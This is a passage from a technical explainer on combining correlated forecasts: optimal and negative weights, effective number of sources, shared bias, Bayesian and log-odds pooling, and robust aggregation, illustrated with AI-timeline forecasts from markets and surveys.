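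The survey's weight is zero when the correlation equals $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$, which here is 0.8. This happens, for example, when the survey is a noisy copy of the market. Suppose respondents look up the market's date before answering and add mistakes of their own, with a typical size of 0.75. The survey's error variance is then $1^2 + 0.75^2 = 1.25^2$, and its correlation with the market is 0.8. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) describe the same case in *Too similar to combine?* and point out that it is best to ignore the copy, which contains no information about AI that the market lacks.

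### Negative weights

With a correlation of 0.9, the best weight on the survey is −0.4. The survey's forecast of 2037 is five years later than the market's 2032, so the combined forecast is 2030, earlier than the market's by 40% of that gap.

This is because the survey's error tends to be in the same direction as the market's, but larger. At this correlation, it is on average $0.9 \times 1.25 = 1.125$ times the market's, so when the market is four years late, the survey is on average four and a half years late. A survey date later than the market's is therefore evidence that both are late, and the gap indicates how late the market probably is.

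Correlation alone doesn't produce a negative weight. Suppose a misleading report shifts both sources by the same number of years, and each source also has independent errors of its own. The covariance then equals the variance of the shared error, which can't exceed either source's total error variance, so neither weight can be negative. The shared error cancels out of the weights, which depend only on the independent errors. At a correlation of 0.9, the covariance is 1.125, which exceeds the market's error variance of 1. This can happen only if whatever misleads both sources shifts the survey more than the market.

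According to Radchenko and colleagues, negative weights are useful when all the sources err in the same direction, because an average with positive weights always stays within the range of the forecasts. Most recent AI forecasts have been too late, but negative weights would not reliably correct this, because they move the combined forecast away from the weaker source, whether that source's forecast is earlier or later. If the survey forecast had been 2027 instead of 2037, the same weights would have given 2034.

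Practitioners distrust negative weights, partly because the results are hard to defend. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, acknowledge that some decision makers might think it unreasonable for a combined forecast to fall outside the range of its sources. A forecaster who gives a survey negative weight would also have to explain why the combined forecast moves two years earlier when the survey's date moves from 2037 to 2042.

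The weights are also very sensitive to their inputs. In the table, raising the correlation from 0.8 to 0.95 moves the combined date from 2032 to 2027. With the correlation at 0.9, lowering the survey's typical error from 5 years to 4.4 changes its weight from −0.40 to +0.04. That is a difference of about seven months, and nobody knows an AI survey's typical error that precisely. Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, consider this instability an important reason why weights that allow for correlation tend to do badly in practice.

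Overestimating the correlation increases the error more than underestimating it. If the true correlation is 0.5 and a forecaster uses the weights for 0.9, the combined variance is 51% higher than the market's alone. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the forecaster uses the weights for 0.5, it is only 10% higher. With a perfect correlation, the formula puts a weight of 5 on the market and −4 on the survey and gives a combined error of zero, which is not credible for any real pair of sources.

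The usual remedy is to set negative weights to zero. Clemen and Winkler describe a similar method, which replaces any combined forecast outside the range of the individual forecasts with the nearest individual forecast. In the example, both methods would change the combined forecast from 2030 to 2032. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) shows that forbidding negative weights has the same effect as reducing the variances and covariances of the affected sources.

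Under that paper's formula, forbidding negative weights here produces the same weights as lowering the survey's assumed typical error from 1.25 to 1.15 and the assumed correlation from 0.9 to 0.87. The ban therefore has the same effect as mild skepticism about extreme estimates. Radchenko and colleagues agree that it makes the weights more stable, but they consider zero an arbitrary cutoff and propose using past data to choose the lowest permitted weight.

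### Many sources

With more than two sources, it is easier to collect the variances and covariances in a table, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The variances are on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair is off the diagonal. The best weights are

$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}} \qquad\quad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

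where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the matrix. The top of the first fraction sets the relative weights, and the bottom makes them sum to one. At these weights, every source's error has the same covariance with the combined error. If one source had a lower covariance than another, shifting a little weight towards it would make the combination more accurate.

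Suppose a forecaster has prices from two markets and one survey, all equally accurate. The markets' errors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and 0.3 with the survey's. The formula gives each market 27% of the weight and the survey 46%. A plain average would give the two markets two-thirds of the weight, although they are close to being one source. Using the best weights instead of equal ones reduces the combined variance only modestly, from 0.64 to 0.62 of a single source's variance.

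Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, credit Bates and Granger (1969) with the weights for two forecasts and Newbold and Granger (1974) with extending them to many. Robert Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) treats the experts' errors as jointly normal, which gives the same weights but a whole probability distribution instead of a single number. Winkler found that this distribution is quite sensitive to how dependent the experts are.

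*Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of the field, traces the basic idea to Laplace, who derived a formula in 1818 for combining two estimates. Laplace concluded that the formula was unusable because he did not know how the errors were distributed. Forecasters of AI have a similar problem, since they have to estimate every entry of $\Sigma$ from a short record. Three sources require three variances and three correlations, while ten sources require ten variances and 45 correlations.

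These weights minimize the average squared error, so a forecast that is three years late counts the same as one that is three years early. Wang and colleagues cite Elliott and Timmermann (2004), who show that the best weights can change a great deal when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. A government preparing for AGI, for example, might well prefer a forecast that is too early to one that is too late.

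### The effective number of sources

Suppose $n$ sources all have error variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. No source deserves more weight than another, so a plain average is best. Its variance is the sum of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, divided by $n^2$:

$$\sigma_c^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right] = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n}$$

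The second way of writing it separates the error that all the sources share from the errors peculiar to each. Averaging more sources shrinks only the part divided by $n$. For comparison, $m$ independent sources would have a combined variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of sources:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For any positive correlation, this never exceeds $1/\rho$, however many sources there are.

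| Sources | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 2,778 | 2,778 | 19.9 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The last row uses the 2023 ESPAI's sample size of 2,778. If the respondents' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average of all their forecasts is only about as accurate as the average of five forecasts with independent errors. If a typical respondent misses a date by 20 years, the survey average would typically miss by about nine years, compared with less than five months if the errors were independent.

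The number of participants is therefore a poor basis for weighting sources. ESPAI had more than ten times as many participants as the 264 LEAP panelists whose answers the Forecasting Research Institute compared. If individuals in both groups were equally accurate and the pairwise correlation between errors within each group were 0.2, the effective number of independent forecasters would be 4.9 for LEAP and 5.0 for ESPAI. Any difference in weight should reflect each group's accuracy and the correlation among its members' errors.

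Focusing on normally distributed errors, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The upper limits on that number "tend to be remarkably low". As more dependent sources are added, the value of their information to a decision maker can also level off well below the value of knowing the outcome for certain.

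The formula for equal correlations shows how steep the decline is. Going from $n$ sources to $n+1$ reduces the variance by

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{n(n+1)}$$

At a correlation of 0.5, a second source removes 25% of the original variance, a third removes another 8%, a fourth 4% and a fifth 2.5%. Adding infinitely many more sources would remove only another 10%. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) call it surprising that, as Clemen and Winkler found, an additional expert whose errors correlate with the others' usually contributes very little.

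Economic forecasts are a good test because they resolve every quarter. Diebold and colleagues used US forecasts from 1968 to 2023, drew random groups of each size 30,000 times and measured the accuracy of each group's average. They estimated correlations between forecasters' errors of 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead people were forecasting. For the next quarter's growth, averaging five forecasters reduced the mean squared error by 16% compared with one forecaster, and averaging fifteen reduced it by 18.5%. For inflation, the reductions were 34% and 39%.

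Real forecasters differ in accuracy and in how correlated they are, and Diebold and colleagues formally tested and rejected the assumption that they are equal in both. But they also proved that the formula is exact for the average randomly chosen group, provided that $\rho$ is the average covariance divided by the average variance. That makes it usable for a survey, where nobody knows the correlation between each pair of respondents. Studies of human judgment that Clemen reviews also support using small groups. Hogarth (1978) recommended consulting 6 to 20 forecasters, and more of them if they differ more. Libby and Blashfield (1978) found that the first two or three provided most of the improvement.

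A low effective number can be misleading on yes-or-no questions. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and each forecaster's probability is typically off by 10 percentage points, independently of the others. Whichever way the event turns out, all the forecasters are wrong by roughly 50 percentage points in the same direction. Their errors have a correlation of 0.96, so the effective number is barely above one, even though averaging a large crowd would recover the true 50% almost exactly. The shared error comes from the unpredictability of the outcome, so it isn't evidence of whether the forecasters copy one another.

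### When a less accurate source is worth more

Good sources with correlated errors add so little that a less accurate source can be more useful. Suppose a forecaster has one source with an error variance of 1 and can add another. The next table compares four candidates, each combined with the original at the best weights.

| Candidate's typical error | Correlation with the original | Candidate's weight | Cut in variance |
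|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 50% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 26% | 18% |
| 2.0 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 3.0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |

Adding the second candidate removes nearly twice as much variance as adding the first, even though its typical error is 50% larger. An independent source with three times the original's typical error removes as much variance as a source that is as accurate as the original but whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the original's. These reductions depend on the weights. A plain average of the original and the candidate in the last row would have two and a half times the original's variance.

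The same trade-off applies to choosing people for a panel, and the best choice depends on the panel's size. Suppose superforecasters have an error variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 between any two of them, while engineers from many fields have a variance of 2 and a covariance of 0.3. The average of $n$ superforecasters then has an error variance of $0.6 + 0.4/n$, and the average of $n$ engineers has $0.3 + 1.7/n$. With four people on each panel, the superforecasters have the lower variance (0.70, compared with 0.73), but with five, the engineers do (0.64, compared with 0.68). With 20, the engineers' variance is 0.39 and the superforecasters' is 0.62.

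*Optimal Forecasting Groups* establishes the general rule for panels that can mix the two types. A small group should consist mostly of the more accurate type, and a large group mostly of the type whose members' errors covary least with one another. A forecaster who already has several AI surveys and markets may therefore gain more from a mediocre forecast made by a different method than from another good survey. Forecasts with different errors are hard to find, however, because even people with unusual methods read about the same AI models.

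### Why no set of weights removes a shared bias

The formulas so far assume unbiased sources. If source $i$ has bias $b_i$, the combined forecast has bias

$$w_1 b_1 + w_2 b_2 + \dots + w_n b_n$$

When every source has the same bias $b$, the combined bias is $b(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n)$, which equals $b$ because the weights sum to one. If a market, a survey and a crowd forecast are all six years late on average, every weighted average of them is also six years late on average, even if some weights are negative.

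Suppose each source also has a typical scatter of four years around the six-year bias. A single source then has an average squared error of $6^2 + 4^2 = 52$, so its typical error is 7.2 years. Averaging unlimited sources with independent scatter would reduce the typical error only to 6 years, while subtracting the bias from a single source would reduce it to 4.

A shared bias doesn't affect the best weights either. Radchenko and colleagues derive the weights that minimize average squared error when the sources are biased. Their formula adds $b_2^2 - b_1 b_2$ to the numerator of the formula for unbiased sources and $(b_1-b_2)^2$ to the denominator, and both terms are zero if the biases are equal. If only one source is biased, it loses weight. In the market and survey example with a correlation of 0.5, a survey bias of one unit (four years) would lower the survey's weight from 29% to 16%.

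Giving one source a negative weight can cancel unequal biases in the same direction, but it can also increase the variance. If one source is six years late on average and another nine, weights of 3 and −2 give a combined bias of zero. But if the sources have equal error variances and a correlation of 0.5, the combined forecast has seven times the variance of either one. Choosing these weights also requires knowing both biases, and a forecaster who knows them can more simply subtract each from its source's forecast, which adds no variance.

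Shared bias can also look like correlation. Diebold and colleagues assume that errors average zero, so if all their forecasters were persistently too optimistic, their estimate of $\rho$ would be higher. A forecaster who wants to correct the bias has to measure it separately. Wang and colleagues describe a standard method from Granger and Ramanathan (1984), which fits the weights by regression on past outcomes and includes a constant that is added to every combined forecast.

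The constant's reliability depends on the record used to estimate it. With four resolved questions and independent scatter of four years, the estimated bias would typically be off by two years. Correcting a single source with it would leave a typical error of about 4.5 years, which is still better than averaging any number of uncorrected sources. This advantage holds only if the bias stays the same, and forecasters who have just been surprised by AI progress may change how they forecast.

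## Bayesian combination of overlapping evidence

Weighting sources by their past errors, or correcting their bias, requires a record of resolved forecasts, and for AI milestones that record is short. Bayesian methods let the combiner fill the gaps with explicit judgments. Before looking at the forecasts, the combiner writes down a prior, which is a probability distribution for the milestone. The combiner then treats each forecast as data, like a reading from an instrument with known faults. *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974) presented the first theory of how to use experts that was fully consistent with the Bayesian view of probability.

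If $x$ is the date of the milestone and $f_1, \dots, f_n$ are the forecasts, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid f_1, \dots, f_n) \;\propto\; p(f_1, \dots, f_n \mid x)\; p(x)$$

The last factor is the prior, and the one before it is the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing this set of forecasts if the milestone arrives in year $x$. Anyone combining the forecasts has to specify this probability for all of them together. A market and a survey that both point to 2035 are strong evidence if their errors are usually unrelated, but weaker evidence if the traders have read the survey.

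In *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), Morris proved that a combiner with a single calibrated expert should multiply the expert's distribution by the prior and rescale the product so that it totals 1. If the prior is centered on 2045 with a typical error of 10 years, and the expert's distribution is centered on 2035 with a typical error of 5, the product is centered on 2037 with a typical error of 4.5. This result is correct only if the expert's evidence is not already in the prior. A combiner who settled on 2045 after reading the same expert's previous report would count part of that report twice.

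### Normal errors and an informative prior

Winkler extended the approach to sources that err together in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*. If the errors are jointly normal with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and no bias, the likelihood is proportional to

$$\exp\left[-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{f}-x\mathbf{1})'\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{f}-x\mathbf{1})\right]$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ is the column of forecasts. Multiplying out the bracket leaves a term in $x^2$, a term in $x$ and a constant, so as a function of $x$ this is another normal curve. Its variance is the $\sigma_c^2$ from the weighting formula, and its center is

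$$\hat{x} = \frac{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{f}}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

With a flat prior, which treats every date as equally likely beforehand, this curve is the final answer, and its center is the minimum-variance combination. Anyone who uses the minimum-variance weights therefore acts as if they knew nothing about the date before seeing the forecasts.

A normal prior with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$ behaves like one more source whose errors are independent of the rest:

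$$\text{combined date} = \frac{\hat{x}/\sigma_c^2 + \mu/\tau^2}{1/\sigma_c^2 + 1/\tau^2}$$

The variance of the result is one divided by the denominator. In the earlier example, a market forecast of 2032 with a typical error of four years and a survey forecast of 2037 with a typical error of five combined to 2033.4 at a correlation of 0.5. Adding a prior of 2045 with a typical error of 10 years moves the date to 2034.9, because the prior gets an eighth of the weight. The typical error of the result is 3.5 years.

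Wrongly treating the market and the survey as independent leaves the combined date at 2034.9 but shrinks the estimated typical error to 3.0 years. Ignoring correlation can therefore make a forecast's range too narrow, and someone who checks only the central date would not notice.

### A bias of unknown size

No weighted average removes a shared bias, but a Bayesian model can include one. Each forecast becomes

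$$f_i = x + b + e_i$$

where $b$ is the bias common to all the sources and $e_i$ is the rest of source $i$'s error. The combiner gives $b$ a prior of its own, with mean $\beta$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$. The weights on the sources stay the same. The combined date moves earlier by $\beta$ years, and its variance rises from $\sigma_c^2$ to $\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_b^2$. More sources reduce only the first of those variances, so the typical error can't fall below $\sigma_b$ until the combiner learns more about the bias or the milestone.

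Recent AI forecasts have mostly been too late, so someone combining sources might expect them to be three years late, give or take four. In the running example, correcting for this bias gives a combined estimate of 2030.4 from the two sources, with a typical error of 5.5 years instead of 3.8. Including the prior of 2045 moves the estimate to 2033.8. The three-year correction changes the final answer by only about one year because uncertainty about the bias gives the sources less weight relative to the prior.

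The combiner can update its estimate of the bias as milestones resolve. Suppose the combined forecasts for four milestones turn out to be seven years too late on average. If, apart from the bias, those forecasts were as accurate as the current one and their errors were unrelated, the estimate of the bias would rise from 3 years to 6.3 and its uncertainty would fall from 4 years to 1.7. With only one resolved milestone, also forecast seven years too late, the estimate would rise only to 5.1 years because the prior would have more weight.

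### A prior on the covariance matrix

The entries of $\Sigma$ are also uncertain. Schmittlein, Kim and Morrison (1990) point out that Winkler's formula is optimal only if the combiner knows the forecasters' variances and covariances, whereas in practice people estimate them from earlier forecasts. The resulting combined forecast can be far off. For example, Clemen and Winkler combined growth forecasts from four US economic models whose errors had correlations of 0.82 to 0.96. In one case, the weights were estimated from five past quarters and ran from −2.4 to +3.4. The four forecasts ran from 3.3% to 8.5% and actual growth was 6.8%, but the combined forecast was −9.0%.

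Their remedy is a prior for the covariance matrix. It takes the form of an inverted Wishart distribution, the standard choice for an unknown covariance matrix because normal data turn it into another distribution of the same family. The combiner supplies a guess, $\Sigma_0$, and a number $\alpha$ that says how many past observations the guess is worth. After $n$ real observations with sample covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, the matrix to use is

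$$\Sigma^* = \left[\frac{\alpha\,\Sigma_0^{-1} + n\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}}{\alpha + n}\right]^{-1}$$

For $\Sigma_0$, Clemen and Winkler gave every model the same variance and every pair of models a correlation of 0.7. Because this guess treats all the sources alike, it implies equal weights. The data can make the weights unequal, but this takes more data when $\alpha$ is larger.

For example, suppose we estimate from five resolved questions that the typical error is four years for the market and five for the survey, with a correlation of 0.9. These estimates gave the survey a negative weight earlier. The guess is that both variances equal the average of the two estimated variances and that the correlation is 0.7.

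| Prior sample size α | Weight on market | Weight on survey | Combined date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no prior) | 1.40 | −0.40 | 2030.0 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2032.1 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2033.5 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 2034.3 |

A guess that counts as only five observations is enough to remove the negative weight. Many textbooks average the matrices instead of their inverses. In this example, that makes the weights more equal, giving 0.58 and 0.42 at $\alpha = 20$.

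Choosing $\alpha$ takes judgment, though a long enough record can help. *The use of prior information in forecast combination* (1990) used the data to estimate how strongly to pull the weights toward the initial guess, and found that a strong pull worked best for US growth forecasts. Someone forecasting AI timelines with no comparable resolved questions has $n = 0$, so the weights come entirely from the guess.

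For the guess, Clemen and Winkler suggest assuming equality only within types of source, such as economic models and human judgment. For AI timelines, an analyst could give all surveys one variance and all markets another, with a high correlation within each type and a lower one between the types. That takes five judgments, however many surveys and markets there are.

A normal distribution poorly describes the errors in some AI forecasts. A forecast of 2030 made today can be only a few years too late but many decades too early. *Copula models for aggregating expert opinions* (1996) offers a more flexible model. The combiner first describes each source's errors separately, including any bias or skew, then joins these descriptions with a copula, a function that represents only the dependence between the errors. The paper develops a measure of dependence that a person can assess by judgment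 and uses it to pick one copula from a family. The combiner can therefore assess each source's errors separately from their dependence, but still has to assess both, and both are hard to assess.

### Adding evidence in log-odds

Odds are easiest to work with for a yes-or-no question, such as whether AGI arrives by 2035. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of each independent piece of evidence, so the pieces add on the log-odds scale.

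Suppose the prior is 50% and two sources each give 80%. Each has evidence strong enough to move the odds from 1 to 4. If the evidence is entirely separate, the combined odds are $4 \times 4 = 16$, or a probability of 94%. If both sources rely on the same evidence, the second adds nothing and the combined probability stays at 80%.

For cases in between, Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, starts from how far a source's log-odds are from the prior's. Call this distance $C$. Over many questions, suppose $C$ is normally distributed around $+d$ when the event happens and $-d$ when it doesn't, with variance $s^2$ both times. Dividing the two normal densities and taking the logarithm gives the evidence in one forecast:

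$$\frac{(C+d)^2-(C-d)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{2d}{s^2}\,C = \kappa\,C$$

When $\kappa = 1$ the source is calibrated, and the combiner can take its probability at face value. A value below 1 means the source is overconfident. For $N$ equally good sources with the same correlation $\rho$ between each pair, the combined log-odds are

$$L^* = L_0 + \frac{\kappa}{1+(N-1)\rho}\,\sum_{i=1}^{N}(L_i - L_0)$$

where $L_0$ is the prior's log-odds and $L_i$ is source $i$'s. Two calibrated sources each get a weight of $1/(1+\rho)$. At $\rho = 0.5$ the weights are two-thirds, so the combined odds are $4^{4/3}$, or 6.3, which is a probability of about 86%.

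In this formula, $\rho$ is the correlation between the sources' log-odds among questions that resolved the same way. It is not the correlation between their errors measured against outcomes of 0 and 1, which is high for any unpredictable event.

The total weight on $N$ calibrated sources is $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$, the effective number of sources. Even infinitely many sources at 80% with a correlation of 0.5 would justify only 94%, the same as two independent sources at 80%. For some groups of dependent experts, however, Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, could only put upper and lower bounds on the effective number.

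Overconfidence can cancel the effect of separate evidence. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.75$, each weight is one-half and the combined forecast returns to 80%. Whoever combines the forecasts needs a rough estimate of both $\rho$ and $\kappa$ before moving the result closer to certainty.

The prior matters just as much. In the next table both sources always say 80%.

| Prior | Separate evidence (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.5 | Same evidence (ρ = 1) |
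|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 91% | 80% |
| 50% | 94% | 86% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 64% | 75% | 80% |

In the last row, each source has evidence that lowered its estimate from 90% to 80%. If they have different evidence, the combined estimate should be lower than either. Kahn interprets the prior as the background information that the combiner and all the sources share. A combiner who has information the sources lack should add it as an extra source.

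People often use a prior of 50% by default, which distorts timeline forecasts. Suppose two sources agree on a 20% chance of AGI by 2030, 50% by 2037 and 80% by 2050. Applying the formula at each date with a prior of 50% and $\rho = 0.5$ gives 14%, 50% and 86%. The median stays at 2037, but the range around it narrows, as if the sources had separately found evidence for that year. A prior of 50% at every date is also incoherent, because the chance that AGI has arrived must grow over time, so the prior should be a rising curve. If that curve already passes through 20%, 50% and 80% at those dates, the combined forecast should too.

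### Partial information

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) describes shared evidence as an overlap between sets of information, which is more concrete than a correlation coefficient. In its first example, someone randomly draws a coin from a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see a flip of that coin land heads, so each puts the chance that it is two-headed at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the combined probability is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 4/5. The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine which combined probability is right.

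Evidence can also overlap only partly. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (Babichenko and Garber, 2018) describes three independent clues about an event with a prior of 50%, each right three times out of four. One expert sees the first and second clues, and the other sees the second and third. If all three clues favor the event, each expert has odds of $3 \times 3 = 9$ and reports 90%. Multiplying their odds gives 81, or 99%, but this counts the second clue twice. Dividing by 3 to remove the duplicate gives the correct odds of 27, or 96%.

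Subtracting the duplicate works only if the combiner can tell what it was. Suppose the middle clue, which both experts have seen, favors the event and the other two count against it. Each expert has seen one clue on each side and says 50%, but the three clues together imply 25%. If all three clues are reversed, the experts still say 50%, but the clues together imply 75%. These two patterns together occur about 19% of the time, and when they do, someone who sees only the forecasts can do no better than to say 50%.

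For real questions, where nobody can list the clues, Satopää and colleagues imagine all the information that determines the event as a line of length one. The line consists of many tiny pieces for and against, and the event happens if their sum is positive. Each forecaster sees a fraction $\delta$ of the line, and any two forecasters have a fraction $\lambda$ of what they see in common. The combiner takes each probability's position on a standard normal curve, averages the positions, multiplies the average by

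$$a = \gamma\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{1-\gamma\delta}} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \gamma = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\lambda}$$

and converts the result back into a probability. With complete overlap, $a = 1$ and a plain average of the positions is best. With less overlap, $a$ exceeds 1 and the answer moves away from the prior, which here is 50%. Moving a combined probability in this way is known as extremizing. Forecasters had done it for years because it improved their scores, and this model explains when it should.

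For two forecasters who both say 80%, the model gives these answers:

| Share of the information each one sees | No overlap | Half in common | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 87% | 80% |
| 30% | 99% | 89% | 80% |
| 50% | 100% | 92% | 80% |

The bottom left entry is 100% because the two forecasters each see a different half of the line, so together they see all of it, and both halves favor the event. Satopää and colleagues expect the right amount of extremizing to grow with the number, expertise and diversity of the forecasters, and to shrink when they collaborate, share resources or face a harder question. There is reason to extremize AI forecasts only a little, because the forecasters read many of the same reports and face a very hard question.

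In this model, a calibrated forecaster whose probabilities vary widely across questions knows more than one who always stays near the prior, whereas in the minimum-variance formula a source with more variance is noisier and gets less weight. The covariance between two forecasters' probabilities measures how much information they share, so a combiner can estimate the overlap before any outcomes are known, as long as the same people forecast several related questions and are calibrated.

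In *Partial Information Framework*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015) estimated how much information forecasters used and how much of it overlapped. They studied 100 active participants in the Good Judgment Project, a team in a US intelligence forecasting tournament. In forecasts made one to two months before the questions were due to resolve, superforecasters used an estimated 80% of the available information on average, compared with 50% for ordinary team members and 47% for people working alone. Among the five most active participants, two superforecasters on the same team had relatively high overlap in their information. LEAP's panelists also answer many questions each, so the Forecasting Research Institute could attempt a similar estimate for AI. This would be much harder with ESPAI, where most people answer a few questions once.

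When one source reflects all the information in another, the best combination uses only the better-informed source. If traders have read a survey, understood the respondents' reasons and learned more, the combined forecast should be the market price alone, however far it is from the survey result. Averaging the two would discard some of what the traders know.

### Four rules for one pair of probabilities

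In practice, people mostly choose between a few simple rules. The table applies four of them to sources that give probabilities of 60% and 90% (odds of 1.5 and 9), with a prior of 50%.

| Rule | Combined odds | Probability | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 3 | 75% | One source is right, and the combiner can't tell which |
| Geometric mean of odds | √(1.5 × 9) = 3.7 | 79% | Both have the same evidence but read it with separate slips |
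| Extremized geometric mean, exponent 4/3 | 3.7^(4/3) = 5.7 | 85% | Their evidence partly overlaps (ρ = 0.5) |
| Product of odds | 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 | 93% | Their evidence is entirely separate |

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. If the combiner thinks the two sources are equally likely to have the right model of the world, 75% is the correct answer. But 75% is too cautious if both sources are calibrated and disagree because they have different information. Satopää and colleagues cite a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) that averaging calibrated forecasts produces an underconfident forecast.

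The last three rows all raise the geometric mean of the odds to the power $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$, which is again the effective number of sources, but they use different values of $\rho$. The result is the plain geometric mean at $\rho = 1$ and the full product of the odds at $\rho = 0$. When the prior isn't 50%, the combiner first divides each source's odds by the prior odds, applies the rule, then multiplies the result by the prior odds.

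The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds differ most when one source gives a very low probability. If one source gives 1% and the other 30%, the linear pool is 15.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 6.2%. The choice of method can therefore more than double the forecast for an early AI milestone when one source puts its probability near zero.

The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds also differ in how they handle new evidence. Suppose both sources read a report that quadruples the odds of the event, and update correctly. The 60% becomes 86% and the 90% becomes 97%. The geometric mean of odds gives 94% whether the combiner pools before or after the update. The linear pool gives 92.3% if the combiner pools first and 91.5% if the sources update first. Statisticians call a pooling rule externally Bayesian if it gives the same result in either order.

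Extremizing also violates the unanimity principle. Under this principle, which many people find obvious, one should adopt a probability when two forecasters agree on it. *Unanimity and Compromise Among Probability Forecasters* examines which Bayesian models obey it. The linear pool and the geometric mean do, but the log-odds model does only if the sources hold the same evidence or agree with the prior. When two doctors independently find different reasons to suspect a disease, for example, the patient should be more worried than either doctor is.

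### Unknown dependence and robust rules

The main objection to all these models is that the answer depends on a structure nobody can observe. The combiner in the 80% example has to choose between 80% and 94%, but can't determine which is right from the forecasts alone. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, compares the problem to a patient with several test results. If one test tends to give a false positive whenever another does, treating them as independent makes the patient overestimate the chance of disease. Tests for different subtypes may complement each other. Someone who knew all the statistical relationships between the tests could calculate the right probability, but patients rarely have that data.

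Babichenko and Garber prove that a combiner who initially knows nothing about the clues can learn from a long enough series of outcomes to combine the forecasts optimally, provided that different patterns of clues always lead to different forecasts. The two experts who share a middle clue fail this condition, so no amount of data would be enough for them. When the condition holds, the number of rounds needed doesn't grow exponentially with the number of experts and clues. The proof also requires each expert to use the same clues in every round. AI forecasters have few outcomes to learn from, and the evidence they rely on changes with each generation of models.

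A Bayesian can also put a prior on the structure. In the coin example, suppose the combiner thinks it equally likely that the forecasters watched the same flip or different flips. Both see heads with probability 3/4 if there was one flip and 5/8 if there were two, so their agreement slightly favors a single flip, raising its probability to 55%. Weighting the answers of 2/3 and 4/5 by these probabilities gives 73%. This answer is sensible, but it depends on the initial 50–50 guess, for which the combiner had no evidence.

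Robust aggregation replaces that guess with a rule that does tolerably well under any structure the combiner considers possible. If the right answer to the 80% example could be anywhere from 80% to 94%, reporting 87% is the safest choice under the Brier score, because the expected score is then at most 0.005 worse than with the right answer. Reporting either end of the range could make it 0.02 worse. However, if the right answer is at one end, reporting 87% does worse than reporting that end would have.

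Even this range assumes that clues mean the same thing in combination as they do separately. Babichenko and Garber cite a proof that, with many experts and no limits on how their information is structured, combining a single round of forecasts well is impossible in a very strong sense.

de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, allow every possible correlation but assume that the combiner knows how reliable each source is individually. They look for the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff. When there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, that strategy is to use the best source and ignore all the others.

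In their example, a treatment is worth 30 to a patient with Covid and −20 to one with flu, and both diseases are equally likely. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and fever in 50% and 90%. Treating everyone who coughs guarantees an average payoff of 8.5, and treating everyone without a fever guarantees 6.5. If the symptoms are independent within each disease, the best policy is to treat everyone except patients with a fever and no cough, for an average payoff of 8.75. Under the least favorable correlation, that policy's payoff falls to 7.5. Ignoring fever and treating everyone who coughs therefore yields 0.25 less than that policy if the symptoms are independent, but 1 more in the worst case.

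Ignoring a source does more harm when that source has a lot of separate evidence. Someone who follows only the best source will report 80% even when a second source has independently reached 80% and the right answer is 94%. The worst case may also be very unlikely. Someone with good reason to think that two sources use different evidence would waste that knowledge by preparing for every conceivable correlation.

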